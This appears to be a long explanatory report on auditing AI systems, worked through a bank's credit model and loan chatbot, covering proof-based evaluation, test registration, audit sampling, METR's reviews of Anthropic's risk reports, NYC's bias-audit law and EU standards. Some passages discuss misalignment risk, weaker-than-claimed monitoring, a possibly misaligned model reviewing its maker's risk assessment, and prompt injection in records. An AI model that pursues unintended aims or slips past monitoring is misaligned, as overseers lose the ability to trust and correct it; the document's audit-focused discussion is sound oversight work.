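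If the credit model is a simple regression, the bank could prove its results on 2,000 test applications in under four minutes. Proofs for the chatbot would take much longer because a language model needs a separate one for every token. A 300-token answer from nanoGPT would take almost ten days of computing, although several computers could share the work, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT. These figures are from early 2024, so newer software may do better, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

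South and colleagues suggest giving a model's answer immediately and proving later that the model produced it, perhaps only if someone asks. An examiner could pick past loan decisions at random and demand proof that the tested model made them. If the bank had secretly used another model for 2% of applicants, an examiner who checked 150 random decisions would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one made by the other model.

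The proof covers only the calculation. If someone typed in the wrong income, the bank can still produce a valid proof that the model refused the applicant. The simplest version of the method also publishes the test inputs and outputs, which a bank can't do with its customers' data. Keeping them private takes extra proofs and more computing, and outsiders then need another way to check that the test data were suitable.

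### Commit to the test plan and record every run

An enclave can produce a genuine result from a test on only 20 women, or from a dataset from which someone has already removed difficult cases. South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". People still have to judge whether the test suits the claim, but the bank can make it harder for anyone to choose the test, or the result, after seeing how the model did.

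Suppose a developer tests three versions of the credit model on the same data, gets ratios of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.81, and stores only the last, which passes the 0.80 floor. The stored record is unaltered, correctly dated and really did come from the stated model, but a reader can't see that the developer needed three attempts. To prevent this, the bank can commit to a plan and number its runs:

1. Before testing, the model owner writes down the model version, the hash of the test data, the groups to compare, the metric, the limit, the number of runs and the acceptable reasons for discarding one.
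2. The bank timestamps the plan's hash and sends it to someone outside the development team. If the plan has to stay secret for now, the bank adds a long random number before hashing it, and reveals both later.
3. The test software gives each run a number and adds a "started" record to the hash chain before the run begins. It adds another when the run passes, fails or crashes.
4. The final report lists every run. If a run started but has no result, someone has to explain why.

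Without the "started" record, a developer could hide a bad run by stopping it early. The enclave publishes its own score, but Schnabl and colleagues' security analysis doesn't cover attacks that block communication, so an operator might still keep a bad score out of the public log by cutting the connection. If the outside party already has the hash of the "started" record, the missing score is obvious.

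Test runs outside the platform are harder to detect. A developer could copy the test data to a laptop, try 20 versions there and open the official register only when one passes. The platform would then show only one run, a successful one. The best defence is to keep the test data away from developers, either by leaving it with the validator or by having a tester send it encrypted to an enclave that returns only an overall score. The validator should also limit the number of attempts, because developers can learn how to pass from the scores alone.

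If a plan has to change, for example because a data file is corrupted, the bank should add a dated amendment that gives the reason, and keep the original plan and any results from before the change. An examiner can then decide whether the reason is convincing, which isn't possible if the bank replaces the plan.

### Fabricated and pre-filled evidence

People can also make up evidence before it reaches the platform. In 2026, according to Inc., anonymous accusers alleged that Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar security audits, had fabricated evidence of security controls and generated identical audit reports. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the accusers as former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. They alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, and that draft reports contained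 the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

Delve denies faking evidence, points out that independent audit firms issue the reports, and attributes the similarities to standard templates. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacts with audits. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had stolen company data and mixed it with fabricated claims in a smear campaign.

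The AICPA, the professional body that sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. In May 2026, it issued advice to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs may need to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 audits, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because the firm didn't tailor them to each client, the audits don't meet professional standards.

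Similar wording is weak evidence of fabrication, because templates are normal in this work. Details that ought to differ but don't are more suspicious. Two banks with different customers are unlikely to have the same list of risks, the same number of sampled decisions and no failed checks. A bank that receives a report from an AI supplier should look for facts that could be true only of that supplier.

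Timestamps can expose a conclusion written before the evidence arrived. If the platform timestamps every draft on creation, an auditor's conclusion dated 3 March stands out when the evidence arrived on 20 March. But timestamping invented board minutes won't reveal that the meeting never took place. An examiner has to ask the people who supposedly attended.

A real test can also mislead if the examiner sees a false picture of the system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), a grand jury indicted a former manager for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform. ClearanceJobs (2025) quotes the department's allegation that the manager told others to hide the system's true state from outside assessors during tests and demonstrations. ProPublica reports that the manager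 has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, the manager's former employer, was not charged and says it brought the matter to the government itself.

An assessor can make this kind of deception harder with the credit model by choosing past decisions from the live logs and rerunning them during the demonstration. If the scores differ, or the demonstration model's hash doesn't match the live model's, the bank is showing the assessor a different model from the one it uses to score applicants.

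## Examine the evidence as an auditor or regulator

Someone independent still needs to test signed and protected records. For the bank's credit model, an auditor hired by the bank or a financial supervisor following up complaints could do this. A notified body wouldn't normally be involved, because credit scoring doesn't require one. An auditor gets whatever access the contract grants, but a supervisor has more power under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, which entitles it to the documentation and the training, validation and test data. The supervisor can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

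### Fix the scope and criteria

The examiner starts by writing down what the examination covers and what counts as a pass. "Is the credit model responsible?" is too vague, because two competent people could look at the same evidence and disagree. A workable version might be:

- **Scope:** version 3 of the model, personal loans, decisions from January to June 2029
- **Criteria:** women's approval rate is at least 80% of men's, every override has a recorded reason, and staff investigated every alarm within the bank's own deadline
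- **Errors that matter:** any error that turns a pass into a fail, or that affects more than 1% of applicants

Under these terms, storing a ratio as 0.90 instead of 0.89 would not matter much, but storing it as 0.81 instead of 0.79 would.

A narrow scope can produce a true but misleading conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error", in which the auditor examines one component and treats the result as if it covered the whole organisation. The paper is about companies that build the most capable models, but the bank could run into the same problem. An audit of the credit model alone would leave out the loan officers, whose overrides can lower the women-to-men ratio even when the model's own ratio is fine. If the bank asks to remove the overrides from the scope halfway through the audit, the auditor's report should mention the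 request.

### Check who pays the examiner

Some companies sell both an assurance platform and an audit of the results. This is convenient for the bank, since the auditor already knows the software, but it creates two conflicts of interest.

The auditor may have to criticise its own company's product. For example, the platform might divide the wrong way and count bad credit as the favourable outcome, the mistake that turned 0.897 into 0.787 for the German Credit dataset. An auditor who checks the result with the same function will get 0.787 again and report that the figures match, but one who writes a separate calculation from the raw records will find the mistake.

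The other problem is a financial conflict of interest. If a bank pays one company €100,000 a year for the platform and €20,000 for the audit, the company risks losing both payments if its auditor refuses to sign. Separate companies can have a similar conflict if the audit firm depends on the platform for customer referrals. The allegations against Delve concerned this kind of relationship between a platform and audit firms.

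Even auditors that sell only audits are usually paid by the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and people who move between auditing and industry to observe cooling-off periods. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. If each auditor independently had a 20% chance of passing a weak file, a bank that quietly tried five would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that passed it.

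The bank's board, not the team that built the model, should choose the auditor, and the fee should not depend on the result. If the bank still wants to buy both services from one company, the auditor should at least recalculate the important results with software from another source, and the report should disclose the relationship on its first page.

### Trace claims to their sources

The examiner picks an important claim in the file, such as "the approval ratio was 0.90", and traces it back to its source. The claim should lead to a stored test result, the result to a dataset, and the dataset to real applications. At each step, the examiner compares the number, the date and the model version.

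METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found a mistake this way in a report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response to a question as a negative response, which a reader with only the summary could not have noticed. The survey covered 20 people, so one answer was 5% of the result.

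METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, so correcting the count would not have made the survey strong evidence. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its review of the original alongside an updated review, so readers can see what METR criticised before the company fixed it.

To find records missing from the file, an examiner has to start from the source and check it against the file, because tracing a claim back to its source can't reveal them. For example, the examiner could take application numbers from the bank's main lending system, which the AI platform doesn't control, and look for the matching log entries. If 3 of 100 applications have no entry, the platform's log is incomplete, even if it is labeled complete.

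### Sample the records

The bank's log may have 10,000 loan decisions, too many for a person to read. The examiner can define what makes a record defective and then check a random sample. Here, a record is defective if it lacks the model version, the inputs or the reason for an override.

The calculation is the same as for clean test runs. If 5% of the records are defective, the chance that 59 random picks are all fine is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one defective record.

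| Share of records that are defective | Chance that a sample of 59 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |

Once a log is large, its size hardly affects how many records an auditor needs to sample. The auditor needs 51 records from a log of 200, but 59 from a log of either 10,000 or a million.

If all 59 records are fine, the defect rate is probably below 5%, which still allows for almost 500 defective records out of 10,000. If one of the 59 is defective, the best estimate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The examiner should not replace the defective record with another one, because that would leave only good records in the sample.

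A random sample is also a poor way to find problems in a small group. If officers overrode 200 of the 10,000 decisions, a sample of 59 would contain about one override on average, and nearly a third of such samples would contain none. The examiner could take a separate random sample of overrides. They could also pick records that look risky, such as refusals just below the cut-off or decisions made while the monitor was down. Picking risky records is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are.

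The examiner should draw the random sample personally, or watch someone do it. If the bank picks 59 "typical" records, none of these calculations apply.

### Rerun tests and interview staff

Next, the examiner repeats the tests that matter most. For the credit model, the examiner counts approvals in the stored decisions and recalculates the ratio, which should match the reported ratio exactly. If it doesn't, the likely reasons are a different version of the data, a different formula or an altered result.

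For the loan chatbot, the examiner compares error rates. Suppose the bank reported 25 wrong answers out of 1,000, and the examiner finds 45 in a fresh set of 1,000 random questions. If the true error rate were the same in both sets, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the examiner marks more strictly than the bank did, the questions have changed, or the chatbot has got worse. The examiner can re-mark some of the bank's original answers to find out which.

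Interviews can reveal things that tests don't measure, such as how many versions the team tried before the one in the file. The examiner might ask the developer and the validator this separately. If the developer remembers 12 and the register shows three, the examiner needs an explanation for the other nine. Open questions are better than leading ones. "Do you investigate alarms?" will almost always get a yes, while "What happened the last time an alarm went off?" should get an account that the examiner can compare with the log.

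People also misremember things and may worry about their jobs, so an examiner should usually check what they say in an interview against a record or a test before relying on it.

### How much access the examiner needs

| Access | What the examiner can do with the credit model | What the examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented applications and read the scores | How the model treats the cases tried |
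| Model internals | Read the weight given to each input, and search for inputs that cause failures | Which inputs drive the scores, including in cases nobody tried |
| Training data | Look for missing groups, wrong labels and overlap with the test data | Whether the test was fair and where the model may be weak |
| Internal documents and staff | Read failed tests, complaints and minutes, and ask about them | What the bank knew, and whether it followed its own rules |

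An examiner learns different things from each type of access, so one who can inspect the model's internals but has no documents can't tell whether the bank hid a failed test.

Queries can also miss rare faults. Suppose the model wrongly refuses everyone from one postcode in 5,000. An examiner who submits 1,000 applications with random postcodes has only about an 18% chance of trying that postcode. If the model is a simple scorecard, someone with access to its internals could find the faulty entry in minutes. A large language model is far harder to read because it has billions of parameters, but access to them still helps.

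*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that auditors who can see inside a model can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. It also calls for auditors to see code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Anthropic went further than most companies had in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

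Companies have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A bank has to protect its customers' financial records, and a fraudster who knew the exact scoring rules could write an application to fit them. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak.

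Most of these objections are reasons to control access, not to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise information too sensitive to share directly, though an auditor who relies on such a summary needs some way to check it. Secure hardware can also run a test without showing either side the other's secrets.

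More access doesn't always make an audit better. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed a journalist who called inside access "a trap" because it gives such a limited view. The journalist found that analysing a system's outputs from outside could reveal more. Another auditor complained that companies usually admit people who are willing to praise the technology. Companies often ask researchers to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company time to prepare. An examiner of the bank's chatbot should therefore send some questions as an ordinary customer, without warning, even if the bank has offered to show everything.

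### State a conclusion and its limits

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and the same distinction is useful for AI systems:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interviews, comparisons of figures, a few records | Larger samples, repeated tests, and checks on whether the controls work |
| Form of the conclusion | "We found nothing to suggest that the approval ratios are materially wrong" | "In our opinion, the approval ratios are correct in all material respects" |
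| Risk that the conclusion is wrong | Higher | Low, but not zero |

In a limited assurance report, the auditor states only that they found nothing wrong, which readers can easily mistake for confirmation that nothing is wrong. An auditor who did almost no work could truthfully write the same thing, so the report has to list what the auditor did.

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less without verification and examines the whole company.

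They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires the auditor to have more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so for now anyone reading a frontier AI audit has to accept some risk that the company misled the auditor.

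The scale wasn't designed for banks, but it suggests a useful addition to any audit report, which is a list of what the auditor took on trust. For the credit model, the conclusion might contain the following:

- The auditor recalculated all six monthly ratios, and they matched the stored results.
- One override out of a random sample of 59 had no recorded reason.
- The auditor took the sex recorded on application forms on trust.
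- Nobody could test whether the refused applicants would have repaid.
- The conclusion applies to version 3 and lapses if the bank retrains the model.

The last point follows another proposal by Brundage and colleagues, that findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. The bank's platform could mark the audit as out of date as soon as version 4 goes live.

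### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The bank's auditor can recalculate an approval ratio, but many claims about advanced AI are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One of the eight main claims in its argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which no agreed test can confirm or refute.

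In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

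They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An examiner can therefore agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. METR had done the same in May. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the earlier report based on that report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company that quotes only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would leave out the more useful part of the finding. The agreement may also be short-lived, since it depends mostly on limits to what the models can do, and models are improving quickly.

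Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions. But when a company can block unfavourable reviews, readers can't tell how many it has blocked. The October review is more convincing than most reviews done under these terms because it criticises the company that could have blocked it.

With deeper access, METR learned more but could publish less of it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The same work led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could largely share its highest-level conclusions about risk,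 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and described what was missing.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers could judge more for themselves.

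*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence instead of checking existing claims one by one. If they publish it, rival companies can copy what works, and outside scientists can form their own opinions. Readers can also tell which evaluators are good, which is nearly impossible if an evaluator publishes only a verdict.

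Anthropic answers that evaluators can examine confidential material and share their evidence and conclusions. This is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but less persuasive for commercial secrets, because the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

People also dispute METR's independence. Under Anthropic's stated standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that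 Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR has published criticism, which is at least some evidence that the relationship hasn't silenced it.

### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps to choose people for jobs or promotions. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates at least 10 business days before it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July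 2023, with penalties starting at $500.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

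For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audit reports from only 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8, possibly because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results didn't post them.

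In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that the department had already checked and found 17 potential violations it had missed. The department had found one. Although the 17 violations are unproven, the gap is far too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

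Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants often don't know that software screened them. The department had particular trouble detecting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, and those are the cases where enforcement matters most.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department has committed to adopting most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active inspections should help, but they won't remove employers' discretion, which comes from the law's definition of a covered tool. A better rule would require every employer with a hiring tool to post either an audit or its reason for not needing one. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers to register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk category.

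### The tools that auditors have

New York's inspectors had trouble finding the systems they were supposed to check, and auditors have few tools for this. Ojewale and colleagues sorted their 390 audit tools by stage of the audit:

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to audit and the people they may harm | 45 |
| Standards | Choose principles and criteria, and document systems | 194 |
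| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to models and data | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence about a system's behaviour from outside | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and other properties | 126 |
| Communication | Explain the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to harm | 14 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower counts for most stages, such as 184 for standards and 116 for performance, but the pattern is the same. The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage.

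The standards category is large, but it includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and only 8% of its tools came with any code or data. A statement that AI should be fair is little help to an auditor who needs to know whether the bank's 80% floor is suitable. Only six tools helped affected people take part in setting the standards.

Whoever builds a tool may also control what auditors can see. For-profit organisations built 75% of the tools for controlled access but only 19% of those for collecting data from outside. Collecting data from outside gives auditors more freedom but takes more work, partly because the tools often need repairs.

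These findings are limited because the researchers searched from August 2022 to September 2023, mostly in English, and found most of their 35 interviewees through their own contacts in North America and Europe. The counts predate newer products such as Singapore's Project Moonshot, so they don't measure today's market share. But they explain why an auditor with good tools could calculate a fairness ratio in seconds and still struggle to find out which companies use the model or to get anyone to fix it.

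### Language models as assessors

A language model could read all 10,000 decision records instead of 59, and compare a technical file with each article of the AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* tests the second task by comparing models' judgements of compliance with those of legal experts. Leading models had mixed results in the initial experiments. The benchmark's documents describe invented systems, so even perfect agreement would show only that a model judges a file as the experts do, not that it can tell whether the file is true.

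Agreement figures also need careful reading. Suppose experts examine 100 files and find 90 adequate and 10 inadequate. A model that approves everything agrees with them on 90% of the files, although it is useless. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the model that approves everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Suppose another model flags 12 files, including 8 of the 10 inadequate ones. It agrees with the experts on 94 files. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 80.4%, so kappa is about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. The second model's raw agreement is only four percentage points higher than the first's, but it is far more useful. It still approved two inadequate files, and an auditor should find out which ones.

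No model can agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other, which limits how high these figures can go. In the study by Sovrano and colleagues, for example, the three legal experts disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers. A very high score on such questions may therefore mean that the researchers removed the hard cases.

For now, a good use for a language model is selecting records for people to examine. Suppose it reads the 10,000 decision records and flags 300 as suspicious. The auditor examines those, then takes a random sample of 59 from the other 9,700. Even if all 59 are fine, up to about 485 of the unflagged records could be defective. An auditor who needs more certainty has to take a larger sample, even if the model reports high confidence.

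The bank shouldn't choose the model or write its instructions, because an instruction to "focus on serious problems" could hide many small ones. The auditor should also check the records for prompt injection.

Independence also matters when the reviewer is software. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The review may catch mistakes, and it costs little. But the company that wrote the assessment also trained the reviewer, so the review is first-party work in ISO/IEC's terms. If the model were misaligned, its review would also be suspect.

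## Decide what can be standardised

A supervisor who examines one bank can ask why it chose its fairness limit, its log fields and its test questions. A supervisor with files from 50 banks has a harder job, because each bank made its own choices and the results may not be comparable. Shared standards could help, but people who call for "AI standards" may mean any of five things:

| What a standard can fix | What exists | What it makes comparable | What people still have to judge |
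|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and data format | ISO/IEC definitions, OSCAL | Records from different companies and platforms | Whether the records cover the right things |
| Management process | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | How companies assign, review and correct AI work | Whether a particular system is good enough |
| Test method | AILuminate, Singapore's AI Verify, European drafts | Scores from systems that took the same test | Whether the test resembles the real use |
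| Pass mark | Very little, apart from borrowed rules such as four-fifths | Passes and failures | Whether the limit suits this use |
| Competence of assessors | ISO/IEC 42006, accreditation, a planned UK profession | The minimum skills of examiners | Whether this examiner did a good job |

Even a simple term like "approval rate" can need a standard definition. Suppose two banks have identical records. At each, 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied for loans, 100 women and 20 men withdrew before a decision, and the bank approved 486 women and 588 men. The first bank leaves out the withdrawn applications and reports approval rates of 54% for women and 60% for men, a ratio of 0.90. The second counts every application and reports 48.6% and 58.8%, a ratio of 0.83.

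A shared definition of "approval rate" would remove the difference, and a shared format would let the supervisor's software read both results. The supervisor would still have to decide whether the ratio is acceptable and find out whether so many women withdrew because loan officers discouraged them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify against it

The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. It also compares its controls with the 38 listed in an annex and records why it left out any of those listed.

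Before issuing a certificate, a certifier reads the organisation's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. For example, it covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit.

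Accreditation of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 is still fairly new. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation by UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, and another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS was watching certifiers carry out audits in Britain, the US, China and India. It described this work as accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and didn't mention ISO/IEC 42006, so a buyer should ask which standards a certifier's accreditation covers.

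A bank can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone outside the bank testing its credit model. UKAS examines the certifier, the certifier examines how the bank manages AI, and the bank examines the model. Suppose one bank requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's, and another bank's credit committee accepts 60%. If both banks follow their procedures, record their results and act on failures, both could earn a certificate. The certifier might question the reasons for the 60% limit, but the standard sets no minimum for this ratio.

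Certifiers also work from samples. If a bank has 40 AI systems and the auditor picks five at random to see how staff applied the procedures, the credit model has only a 12.5% chance of being among them.

A certificate is still useful to a customer because a supplier that has one is more likely to know which systems it runs, who is responsible for each and what to do when one fails. But the customer should read the scope first, because a supplier can get the department that builds its recruitment software certified and leave out the one that builds its chatbot.

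### The first harmonised standard for the AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026, one standard had been cited in the Official Journal, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

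The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system, although adopting it would have been quicker. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in what the management system is for. Risk in ISO/IEC 42001 relates to an organisation's objectives, whereas in the AI Act it means the probability and severity of harm. If the bank wrongly refuses someone a €2,000 loan, it might lose €100 in interest, while the applicant might lose a job because they can't buy a car. A bank that thinks mainly about its own objectives could easily rank the risk to the applicant too low.

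CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published in late July, announced that "this standard changes everything". CEN and CENELEC's members sell the standards, so they have a reason to promote them. But a company that followed EN 18286 gained no presumption of conformity until October.

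CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard released for comment, is for providers of AI systems. It covers their compliance strategy, design controls, testing, data management, suppliers, monitoring, incident reports, records and staff responsibilities. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a chatbot that customers find slow and annoying could still be of high quality.

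| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| For | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Aim | Responsible management of AI, in line with the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Choice of controls | The organisation chooses, and explains what it left out | The provider can't pick from a list |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | A presumption for the parts of Article 17 it covers |

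Harmonised standards can't leave a provider to make arbitrary decisions, such as which controls to select from a list, as adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The row on controls reflects this rule. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards similarly calls for clear wording and reproducible tests. This makes sense, since the presumption would mean little if each company could choose which requirements to meet.

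EN 18286 helps providers less than its status suggests. The draft's table of legal coverage includes risk management only if the provider's system for it complies with Article 9, and the standard for Article 9 isn't finished. So a start-up that fully follows EN 18286 must still justify its own method of managing risk. The standard helps banks even less, because their governance under financial law already counts as meeting most of Article 17.

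The drafts that matter more for the credit model are among those still to come:

| Draft | Subject | What the bank could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Assessing harm to applicants and deciding what risk to accept |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias, and the quality of data | Checking past applications for bias and gaps |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Deciding what loan officers need to see and be able to do |
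| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Choosing and reporting performance measures |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Protecting the model and its data |

About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They mainly found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The right level of detail is hard to set because the same standards have to work for credit models, exam scoring and recruitment. A test precise enough for one may make no sense for another.

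If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can reconsider writing common specifications itself. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### What the European Ombudsman asked for

The Commission's reply was part of an inquiry into who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, had complained that large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't see who was involved. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes made public.

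The Commission answered that the work needs technical experts from industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so nobody can use it to check the claim. Experts who described themselves as independent might also be consultants with clients in the industry.

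The number of experts is also a poor measure of their influence. The EU gives ANEC, a consumer group, an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work of all kinds, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Both are active in the AI committee. ECOS, an environmental group, gets €833,000 but seems mostly to follow the AI work without taking part.

The choice of experts can affect what a standard says. For example, a committee writing a standard on bias might have to choose between the overall approval ratio and approval rates among creditworthy applicants. An expert who works for a lender might sincerely prefer the approval ratio, even though it can hide wrongful refusals. Readers should at least be able to find out where that expert works.

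In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), dated 25 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. On 27 November, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent and had suggested ways to do so.

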